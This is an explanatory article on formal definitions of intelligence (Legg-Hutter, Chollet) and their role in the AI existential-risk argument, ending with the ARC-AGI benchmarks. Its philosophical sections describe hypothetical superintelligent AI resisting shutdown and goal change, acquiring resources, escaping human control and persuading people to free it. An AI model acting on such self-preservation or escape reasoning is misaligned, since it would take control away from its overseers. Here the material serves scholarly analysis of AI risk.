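# Skill-acquisition efficiency and universal psychometrics as definitions of intelligence in the AI risk argument

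## What does the AI risk argument assume about intelligence?

Since the 1960s, some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. The argument is that people may build machines far more intelligent than themselves, those machines may have goals that conflict with human survival, and nobody may then be able to stop them. Almost every step uses the word "intelligence", and some critics think its meaning changes between steps. If it does, the argument contains an equivocation, and its premises could be true without establishing its conclusion.

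One remedy is to use a single formal definition of intelligence in every premise. The best-known candidate measures intelligence by how much reward an agent earns across a range of environments. Skill-acquisition efficiency and universal psychometrics are alternatives. Whether any of these definitions suits the argument depends on what its premises require.

### Five premises

Authors divide the argument up differently. With its parts separated, it has five premises:

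1. Attainability: AI systems far more intelligent than humans are a realistic prospect.
2. Growth: sufficiently intelligent AI can build more intelligent AI, and so on in a rising series.
3. Power: AI systems far more intelligent than humans could escape human control and do great harm.
4. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
5. Power-seeking: most final goals give an intelligent agent reason to gain resources and resist being stopped.

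Attainability and growth concern whether such systems will exist, and power concerns what they could do. Orthogonality is a reason to doubt that high intelligence would make a machine benevolent, and power-seeking is a reason to doubt that a machine with a dull or harmless goal would leave people alone.

The growth premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was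 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument depends on the definition covering all intellectual activities, which makes skill at designing machines part of ultraintelligence by definition. Under a narrower definition, a machine could be highly intelligent but mediocre at engineering, and the explosion would not follow.

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) turned Good's sketch into an explicit argument. It defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers supports the first stage, that AI is attainable, partly with an argument from evolution. A process without foresight produced human intelligence, so engineers who can look ahead should be able to produce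 it too, and faster. In the later stages, each system creates a significantly more intelligent successor, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation prevents it.

The chain depends on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence, or at least gains of some particular kind, will "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". Chalmers lists several ways in which it may fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

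The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* lists the choice of a quantity as the first of three components of any such hypothesis, followed by accelerating growth and a break in human history. If four machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test, the score doubles at each step. Replacing each score with its logarithm keeps the machines in the same order, but the steps become rises of about 15%, 13% and 12%, so steady proportional growth turns into diminishing returns. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit intuitive judgements of intelligence well enough. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the argument rely on intuition instead of a definition.

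Another version of the argument avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, where systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G again. It also requires a second capacity H that people care about, perhaps some kind of scientific reasoning, and a correlation between the two, so that a high enough level of G brings any given level of H. The usual version uses intelligence as both G and H, which makes the correlation easy to overlook. Chalmers leaves open how far the correlation extends, and warns that correlations among human abilities may not hold in artificial systems.

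The power premise depends heavily on that correlation, because it is capacities for persuasion, strategy, engineering or war that could put a machine beyond control, rather than a high score itself. Chalmers imagines a superintelligence that people have confined to a simulated world. If it can communicate with them and has reason to get out, it can model human psychology and find the messages that will persuade them to release it. This is plausible for a system that excels at everything, but if a system excels only on some narrower measure, somebody has to show that high scores on that measure go with an ability to persuade people.

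The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave orthogonality and power-seeking their standard form in the article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the article, he pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, on which almost every point represents a possible agent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and it may be as odd as counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

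In this thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not require full rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains as anyone would, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still plan superbly, and so could still be highly intelligent. Similarly, if there are moral truths, an agent might lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan just as well. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a machine a chosen goal.

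Power-seeking, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, rests on the same notion of intelligence. An agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will get further if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more computers. It therefore has reason to protect itself and its goal and to acquire resources, although it values none of these for their own sake. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize this. But an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or is surrounded by rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. Power-seeking is thus most dangerous in agents that already satisfy the power premise.

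### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021) state the charge most sharply, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the argument to two premises, the singularity claim and orthogonality. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. It combines attainability and power, and is usually supported by growth. Together, the two premises are supposed to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

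Müller and Cannon accept both premises on their most favourable readings, but object that those readings rely on different notions of intelligence. Defenders of the singularity claim mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. Bostrom's book, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Defenders of orthogonality mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. This fits the informal definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from dozens of earlier ones in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

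With an index on each use of the word, the argument reads as follows:

- Premise 1: AI with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect, and would be out of human control.
- Premise 2: any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goals.
- Conclusion: AI that is superintelligent in both senses poses an existential risk.

This argument is invalid because its premises concern different kinds of intelligence. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not fix the problem, because orthogonality would then apply only to that part, while the machine that escapes control has general intelligence.

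The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one sense of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn. If "intelligence" means general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, including for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that there are better things to care about. An intellect that surpasses humans in virtually every domain should be able to do the same, and anyone who denies this needs to explain why not.

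If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given end, the singularity claim is harder to support. Chess and Go programs already have superhuman skill of this kind, yet they threaten no one, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. In stories where a chess computer becomes dangerous, it realises that it could win more games by seizing the electricity supply or killing its opponents. To realise this, it has to look beyond the game and consider what else might be relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could do what the general does would have more than instrumental intelligence as they understand it. They find it arbitrary to suppose that such a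 machine could recognise that its power supply matters to its chess, but not that some things matter more than chess.

Two further assumptions could restore the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better goal by reflecting. The other is that a machine could recognize what is right and feel no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders of the argument have not openly stated the first, relativist assumption and have offered little justification for it. They add that the second assumption would make orthogonality unnecessary.

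### Whether instrumental intelligence is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent machine would certainly be able to reflect on its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but doubts that this would lead it to revise the goal. Suppose that a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the standard of its present one, so it will choose whichever leads to more paperclips. That will nearly always mean keeping its present goal. One exception would be if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, since changing would then save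 paperclips.

This also answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary, because the machine's goal determines where the line falls. Häggström distinguishes two senses in which a thought may be accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider the thought, or it may be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, it will conclude that the killing, other things being equal, has neither positive nor negative utility. Higher intelligence does not help anyone conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false, and the same may hold for moral propositions when the standard is success at Go. The machine goes beyond the board whenever doing so wins games, but replacing the goal of winning would not win games, so it has no reason to replace it.

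Häggström concedes that the reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if any agent that learned them had to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true, but admits that dismissing it is somewhat circular, since the case for stable goals presupposes that such goals are possible. An intermediate case is also possible, in which the goals of reflective machines drift towards a limited number of end points. But the argument's conclusion concerns a risk, which uncertainty about moral realism lowers but does not remove.

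Häggström makes the stronger case on validity. An agent can widen its view of the means without reconsidering the end, so "intelligence" can have the same instrumental sense in both premises. But his reply depends on two assumptions that remain open. The first is that the machine has a definite and stable final goal. Whether people will build such machines is a question about design, which no definition of intelligence will settle. The second is that its instrumental intelligence is broad enough to apply to power grids as well as Go. Müller and Cannon were right to ask where that breadth comes from. In the Legg-Hutter definition, it comes from the phrase "wide range of environments", and the argument depends on how wide that range is.

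### What a formal definition would have to do

A formal definition could help by making these assumptions visible. Once "intelligence" names a definite quantity, any shift in meaning from planning skill to all-round excellence has to be explicit. A candidate definition should give the word one meaning under which every premise is true, or at least supported.

It is hard to find one definition of intelligence that supports every premise of the argument. If the definition covers all intellectual abilities, as Good's did, the growth premise follows almost at once, but the attainability premise then requires a machine that surpasses every human at everything. Such a broad definition also includes ethical reasoning, which makes the orthogonality premise harder to defend, for the reasons Müller and Cannon describe. With a narrow definition, attainability may be easy to establish from test results,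 but the growth and power premises no longer follow. Each needs a bridge premise, an added claim that links the measured quantity to growth or power. The correlation between G and H in Chalmers's argument is a bridge premise, and "Efficient learners become highly skilled" would be another. Bridge premises are legitimate, but they need their own evidence.

### Intelligence as expected reward

Universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter built from their informal definition, is the formal definition with the longest record in this debate. It relies on algorithmic complexity (written K or H), the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of symbols. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. An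 environment can also be a program that takes in an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so it has a complexity too.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, where the total never exceeds 1. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for the environment, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

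A guessing game from *Universal Intelligence* shows how this works. In each round the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing one head is right in only 18% of rounds and guessing two is right in 81%, so an agent that notices the bias and switches does far better. Suppose the biased game takes three more bits to describe than the fair one, and so has an eighth of the weight. If the fair game has a weight of 1 and we count average reward per round, an agent that always guesses one head scores 0.5 + 0.18/8, or about 0.52. An agent that learns to switch in the biased game scores close to 0.5 + 0.81/8, or about 0.60.

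Orthogonality holds by construction in this framework, because the environment determines what the agent is rewarded for. If the environment begins to reward wrong guesses, a good learner will soon guess wrong on purpose, with the same ability as before. In a narrow sense the agent's one goal is always to maximise reward, but in a broader sense its goal is whatever the environment rewards, so a high score is compatible with any goal that a reward signal can express. However, the framework does not answer the question about reflection. Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI, an idealised agent from the same body of theory, has no means of revising its reward function. The formula also does not give comparable support to attainability, growth or power, because a large weighted sum of rewards does not by itself make an agent good at designing AI systems or evading human control.

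No program can compute the measure exactly, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) noted in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The measure also gives more weight to simple environments. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) write that they know of no serious foundation for this preference.

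Legg and Hutter's formula adds up reward whether or not it comes from learning, which conflicts with their own account of intelligence. An agent whose designer knew about the biased coins will outscore one that has to discover the bias, though the first agent has learned nothing. Yet when Legg and Hutter compare a young child, who adapts quickly, with an adult, who can do more, they say that intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem allows, and that solving a hard problem at once is a matter of experience. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Universal psychometrics is the attempt to measure the cognitive abilities of any system, whether human, animal or machine, and draws on the statistical methods that psychologists use to analyse tests.

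## What does it mean to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills?

Chollet set out his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which begins by criticising how AI researchers had measured progress. They built systems for particular tasks, such as chess or Go, and took high scores as a sign of intelligence. But a developer can get a high score without putting much intelligence into the system, for example by writing human understanding of the task into the program, or by giving the system so much practice that hardly anything in the test is new to it. ARC Prize, an organisation Chollet later co-founded to run tests based on his ideas, likewise says that developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill. In the extreme case, a table that lists the right answer to every possible question would score perfectly without having learned anything.

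Chollet's measure, learning efficiency for short, compares a system's skill with the priors and experience that went into it, and counts only tasks that require generalization. Priors are the relevant information the system has about a task before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

### The system and the skill program

Chollet's formalism separates the intelligent system from the skill program, which the system writes for one particular task. The task presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. The skill program, not the system itself, responds to the situations.

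Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers in ascending order. In the training phase, the system writes a skill program, and the program rearranges a list. The system then uses the score and feedback to update its internal state before writing another program. Chollet calls the whole record of these exchanges a curriculum. When training ends, the system writes a final program and takes no further part. The evaluation phase tests this fixed program on new lists, and the program's skill is its score in that phase.

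So skill belongs to the program, and intelligence belongs to the system that wrote it. Outside the formalism, people who write a chess program likewise show intelligence in writing it, while the program has the skill at chess. The distinction is easy to miss with human players because the person who plays well is also the person who learned to play.

The line between the intelligent system and the skill program can also be drawn in different places. A large language model first learns from a large body of text and then answers questions. If the training procedure is the intelligent system, the text is its experience and the finished model is a skill program. We can also treat the finished model as the intelligent system, in which case the text has become part of its priors, any examples in the user's prompt are its experience, and the skill program is whatever method it uses for the task.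 The two descriptions can give very different scores, so anyone making a claim about a model's learning efficiency has to specify which one they are using.

Some theorists doubt that intelligence requires learning. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to generate further examples of a concept from given ones. Ng imagines a language model that reliably solves a certain kind of problem, with its parameters then fixed and its computation made deterministic. The model can no longer learn, but Ng still counts it as intelligent in that domain. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes a similar point by distinguishing the stock of useful structure a system has from the flow of new acquisition. A deployed system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it keeps the useful structure it has already acquired.

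Chollet can accept almost all of this. He would call Ng's frozen model a skill program, perhaps a superb one. Ng treats Chollet's measure as a second dimension of intelligence, and allows that a system may be highly capable but slow to learn, or the reverse. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about which dimension should be called intelligence. Ng's example also works only if the model starts afresh with every problem, because a model with fixed parameters can still adapt to examples within a single prompt.

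### The terms of the formula

Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty in bits, using algorithmic complexity, H(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. He also uses a relative version, H(x | y), in which the program takes y as input. This is close to zero if y already contains x, and about as large as H(x) if y doesn't help produce x.

Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen threshold of skill, τ, in the evaluation phase. Let Train be the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations. The generalization difficulty of the task is then

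D = H(Sol | Train) / H(Sol)

If the training phase contains only lists of two numbers, the shortest program that sorts them all swaps the numbers when the first is larger. If the evaluation phase has lists of any length, that program is a small part of what the system needs, and D is high. If training had included plenty of long lists, the shortest program that sorts them would probably have been a general sorting method, and D would be close to zero.

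Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution that Train explains, but his formula gives the fraction that Train leaves unexplained. He must intend the formula, because under his description the most difficult task would be one where the training solution already passes the test.

A second version of D also takes account of the system's initial state, S₀:

D = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol)

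Chollet's "developer-aware generalization difficulty" leaves out whatever the developers anticipated and built in, so it covers only what is new to both them and the system. He uses this version in his final formula.

Priors are the share of the solution that the initial state already supplies:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

For experience, Chollet goes through the training phase step by step. At step t the system is in state S_t and receives some data, consisting of a situation, a response and feedback. The experience gained at that step is

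H(Sol | S_t) − H(Sol | S_t, data_t)

which is the amount by which the data shorten the part of the solution that is still missing. Adding up the steps and dividing by H(Sol) gives the total experience, E. Only relevant information counts. A system that knows the capital of every country has no extra priors for sorting lists, and an example that teaches the system nothing new adds nothing to its experience.

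The last ingredient is a scope, a set of tasks with a value, ω, on skill at each. In what Chollet calls the sufficient case, where a system has only to reach the threshold τ on each task, its intelligence is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · τ_T · Σ_C Pr(C) · D / (P + E) ]

The average runs over the tasks T in the scope. The inner sum runs over the curricula C that bring the system up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability, so a curriculum that fails to do so contributes nothing. Chollet's optimal case is the same except that the highest skill the system can reach on each task replaces the threshold. For a single task and curriculum, leaving aside the value, the core of the formula is

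skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett groups Chollet with Legg and Hutter as theorists who equate simplicity with generality. This is only partly right about Chollet. He uses simplicity to measure difficulty, but his formula gives credit for going beyond the simplest program that fits the training. A learner that always adopts that program earns almost nothing. When the program is enough to pass the evaluation, D is usually about zero, and when it is not enough, the learner misses the threshold.

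### Two systems with equal skill

Suppose two systems, A and B, both reach a skill of 1 on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. A starts with 20 of those bits and receives 80 more in training. B starts with 80 and receives 40. Training and the initial state together leave 60 bits unexplained for A and 10 for B.

| System | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
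|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

A test of skill would rank A and B equal, but A scores about seven times as high as B on learning efficiency. B's head start lowers its score by raising the denominator from 1.0 to 1.2 and by reducing the difficulty, since a system that begins with 80 of the 100 bits has at most about 20 left to find. The second effect is much larger. If the difficulty had been 0.6 for both systems, B would have scored 0.50.

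B scores so low because its developers had done most of the generalizing before it started. Still, the formula counts this head start twice, and someone who thought priors should count only as a resource used would give the two systems much closer scores.

### How high the ratio can go

Under certain conditions, the definitions also limit how large the ratio D / (P + E) can be. This is an inference from the definitions, and Chollet does not state it. The logician Yuri Gurevich observes in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that Chollet's paper proves no theorems.

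Write U_t for H(Sol | S_t), the number of bits of the solution that the system still lacks at step t.

1. Before dividing by H(Sol), priors come to H(Sol) − U₀.
2. A deterministic learner computes its next state from its present state and the new data. The next state therefore cannot contain more information about the solution than those two do together, so U_(t+1) is at least H(Sol | S_t, data_t), give or take a small constant.
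3. It follows that the experience gained at each step is at least U_t − U_(t+1). When these differences are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so total experience is at least U₀ − U_end.
4. Priors plus experience are therefore at least H(Sol) − U_end. If the learner ends up holding the shortest solution, U_end is about zero. Dividing by H(Sol) then gives P + E ≥ 1, approximately.

D is never more than 1, so the ratio on a fixed task cannot exceed about 1. The developer-aware version of D cannot be much more than 1 − P, which lowers the limit to about 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

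Any excess over 1 in the denominator comes from information that the learner received but did not keep. A kept everything, while B received 20 bits more than it needed, perhaps because it forgot something and had to learn it again. A learner that wastes nothing scores exactly D, and can score higher only on a harder task or with less of a head start.

The ceiling on the ratio holds only under certain conditions. A learner that guesses at random may find the solution by luck, with information that came from neither its priors nor its data. A learner may also reach the threshold with a longer program that reveals little about the shortest one, in which case P + E can be less than 1. The small constants, including one for every step of training, must also add up to much less than the length of the solution. The ceiling applies only to the ratio, and the size of the whole score depends on the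 units of skill and value. But once those units are fixed, one system can surpass another on the same tasks only by a limited amount, which matters for an argument about machines "far more" intelligent than people.

### The choice of scope and the ordinary meaning of "intelligence"

Different scopes and values can reverse a ranking. Suppose X has a ratio of 0.6 on language tasks and 0.2 on spatial ones, while Y has 0.3 and 0.4. If both carry equal weight, X is ahead by 0.40 to 0.35. If spatial tasks carry three times the weight of language tasks, Y is ahead by about 0.38 to 0.30. The formula does not specify which weights to use.

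Chollet rejects a universal scale and recommends a scope made up of tasks that matter to humans. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that this makes the definition human-centred. It does, but a stated human scope is easier to criticise than a hidden one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers in Chollet's tradition have mostly relied on one class of abstract puzzle, so they may be measuring aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The formula allows a wider scope, so this is an objection to the tests built on it.

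Chen mainly objects that learning efficiency is too far from what people mean by "intelligence". Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so this definition would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula also counts an adult's knowledge as priors, which lowers the adult's score even if the adult learns just as well as the child. One answer is to accept the conclusion, as Legg and Hutter's own comparison of child and adult suggests. But people commonly call a knowledgeable adult more intelligent than a toddler, so the definition departs from ordinary usage.

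Another of Chen's examples is less convincing, because Chollet's formula measures the information a learner needs and not the time it takes. Chen thinks the definition would rank AI systems far above people because they can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, but the formula does not reward quick memorising.

Chen also points out that learning curves can cross. If one student learns quickly at first but slows down at 90% mastery, and another starts slowly but is faster from there on, it is unclear which is more intelligent. Chen concludes that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, but it does not, because the formula compares learners at a stated threshold, τ. The first student may rank higher with τ at 90%, and the second with τ at 99%. The ranking can depend on τ, so the researcher also has to choose τ and defend that choice.

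Gurevich put the general question to Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Valiant agreed that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, and doubted that any model could fit a concept as broad as intelligence. Gurevich thinks learning efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but probably not the whole of it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one, precise enough to guide research, and says it is not the one true definition of intelligence. That is a reasonable defence of the definition as a research tool, but it gives no reason to think that "intelligence" means learning efficiency in other people's arguments.

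### Quantities that nobody can compute

The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. Theorists usually treat this as harmless because a translator lets any general-purpose language run programs written in another, so changing the language changes H by at most a constant. Gurevich objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that Chollet's formula divides one complexity by another. Suppose that D is 1/100 in one language, and that every program in a second language is a million bits longer. In the second language D becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so a task that required hardly any generalization now seems to require close to the maximum.

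The whole ratio changes even more. In Gurevich's second language, A's score rises from 0.60 to about 10,000 and B's from 0.08 to about 8,300. The extra million bits cancel out in priors and experience, which are calculated as differences, but remain in the difficulty. A still leads, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 7, and the ceiling no longer holds, because the constants are no longer small compared with the solution.

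A language that wastes a million bits on every program is contrived, and Gurevich grants that researchers could agree on one carefully chosen language. They would still have to defend the choice, especially for tasks with short solutions, where even a modest constant makes a large difference. Bennett calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" for this reason. In Bennett's view, the complexity of a piece of software depends on the machine that interprets it, and its success depends on the machine and the environment together. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and argues that without some such interpreter all behaviours are equally complex. It objects to complexity as a measure but keeps the idea of efficiency, since it treats intelligence as a matter of how few examples a system needs to generalize.

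No program can compute H, even in an agreed language. Writing a program that outputs the string gives an upper limit, but a shorter program may always exist. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H. If a function f(s) were always within N bits of H(s), then f(s) − N would be a computable lower bound on H. That bound would grow without limit, as H does, but every computable lower bound on H stays below some fixed number.

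Researchers who want a number therefore have to substitute something they can compute. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) defines the g-index, a computable variant of Chollet's formula. The system being tested writes programs as graphs, with blocks for operations and arrows for the flow of data. A task's difficulty depends on the distance, from 0 to 1, between the graph of a correct program and the nearest graph in the training set. Experience is the logarithm of the computing used in training, and priors are a constant.

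They tried the index on four language models, with 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters, after further training on tasks from 16 domains such as searching the web or playing a video. The average distance between training and test tasks was only 0.09, so the models had to generalize very little. The models had also already learned from large amounts of text, and because the index uses a constant for priors, it doesn't measure any differences in what they gained from that text.

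The g-index also partly restores the problem that Chollet set out to solve. Improving performance on a task by 0.1 raises the score for that task by about 80%. Doubling the computing adds only 1 to experience, which lowers the score by less than 2% if priors and experience previously summed to 30. A developer who can turn twice the computing into slightly better performance can therefore still get a much higher score. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose the constants in their formula from trends in their own experiments, and other constants would change this tradeoff.

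*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on a set of game-like environments for testing AI systems, uses program length more modestly. To check that two environments are different enough, the designers look for a single program that solves both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions joined together. If they find one, the environments are probably too similar. This check doesn't need an exact value of H. It also fits Gurevich's view that researchers in practice use algorithmic complexity as motivation and inspiration, and seldom literally. Read that way, Chollet's formula lists what a fair comparison has to take into account, and researchers have to get the numbers by other means.

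### Which priors do people have?

To compare a machine with a person, a researcher needs to know what prior knowledge each started with. The formula doesn't require a list of these priors, because P is whatever information the initial state contains about the solution. But nobody can read a person's initial state, so Chollet relies on core knowledge, the basic concepts that, according to some developmental psychologists, people have at birth or acquire very soon afterwards. He lists objects, agents that pursue goals, numbers, and elementary geometry.

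The list follows the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, drew on research with infants, other primates, and children and adults from different cultures. They found evidence for four systems, which represent objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms, and suggested there may be a fifth. Spelke's *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) lists six. The ARC Prize Foundation's current list for its environments also has four items, but basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, replaces numbers.

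An incomplete list of human priors biases the comparison with machines. If the researcher overlooks a prior that helps people, they seem to learn more efficiently than they do, because some of their performance comes from that prior. To avoid this, Chollet proposes tasks that draw only on a few basic priors, which people have and developers can give to a machine. The comparison is then fair without a complete list of human priors, as long as nothing else people know helps them with the tasks. A designer can make that likely but cannot prove it.

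It is also unclear whether core knowledge is a prior. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, criticise Spelke for assuming that it is simply an innate product of evolution, and for failing to explain how it develops. If infants acquire the concept of an object through experience, the concept counts as experience when the researcher measures from birth, but as a prior when the researcher measures from the age of two. The sum P + E may hardly change, but the developer-aware difficulty will, because a two-year-old has less left to learn. The same person's score can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of starting age.

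### The cost of computation

Chollet's main formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Two systems that have the same priors and experience and reach the same skill receive the same score, even if one takes a second and the other a century. Chollet acknowledges this and lists computing, time, energy and risk as factors that a fuller definition could include. Leaving them out keeps the formula simple, but it lets a system make up for scarce information with enormous amounts of computing without lowering its score.

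Others have tried to include what Chollet's ratio leaves out. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* divides the useful structure a system acquires by the work it dissipates as heat while learning, which gives a figure in bits per joule. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), a paper on agency in living things, adds energy, development and time to the denominator of Chollet's ratio. Any such extension needs a conversion rate between bits, joules and seconds, which adds another choice to those of scope, value and threshold.

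The ARC Prize Foundation avoids having to weigh different resources against each other by counting actions. Its report lists data, time, computing and risk as resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, and uses the number of moves a player makes in an unfamiliar environment as a single measure of them all. It counts only moves that affect the environment, not reasoning steps, calls to other software or retries inside the model, so a machine could compute for hours between moves without lowering its score.

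## How is learning efficiency tested, and what have AI systems scored?

The first attempt to test Chollet's definition was the set of puzzles he published with it in 2019, now known as ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. All three are designed to give every test-taker about the same priors and experience, so that differences in score reflect differences in learning, but none of them computes Chollet's formula.

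### From grid puzzles to games

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or 2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which may have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours.

Suppose the first grid of each pair contains red outlines on a black background. In the second grid, yellow fills every closed outline, while any outline with a gap stays empty. The new grid has two closed outlines and one with a gap, all in unfamiliar shapes. A solver that has learned to fill red shapes with yellow will get the outline with the gap wrong. The right rule depends on the difference between inside and outside, which is part of the elementary geometry that Chollet counts as core knowledge. Knowing a language or school mathematics doesn't help.

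Each task gives only a handful of examples, which limits the solver's experience, and is restricted to core knowledge, which is meant to limit the advantage of any other priors. Each task has its own rule, and the official score comes from hidden tasks, so a developer can't simply store the answers. For ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve them all. These people took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1, because the newer tasks often require several rules in sequence.

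ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead of examples. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions are no advantage.

In a game labelled s5i5, the grid contains coloured parts, and clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates them. A new player has to discover this by clicking and watching what changes, then work out what completes the level. Later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra kept notes on this game in its own shorthand. The note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for three changes, in order, to the parts with colour numbers 8 and 10.

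Only 25 of the games are public. Of the rest, 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private, for the foundation's yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different. The designers also check that random play almost never succeeds, although they allow lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial.

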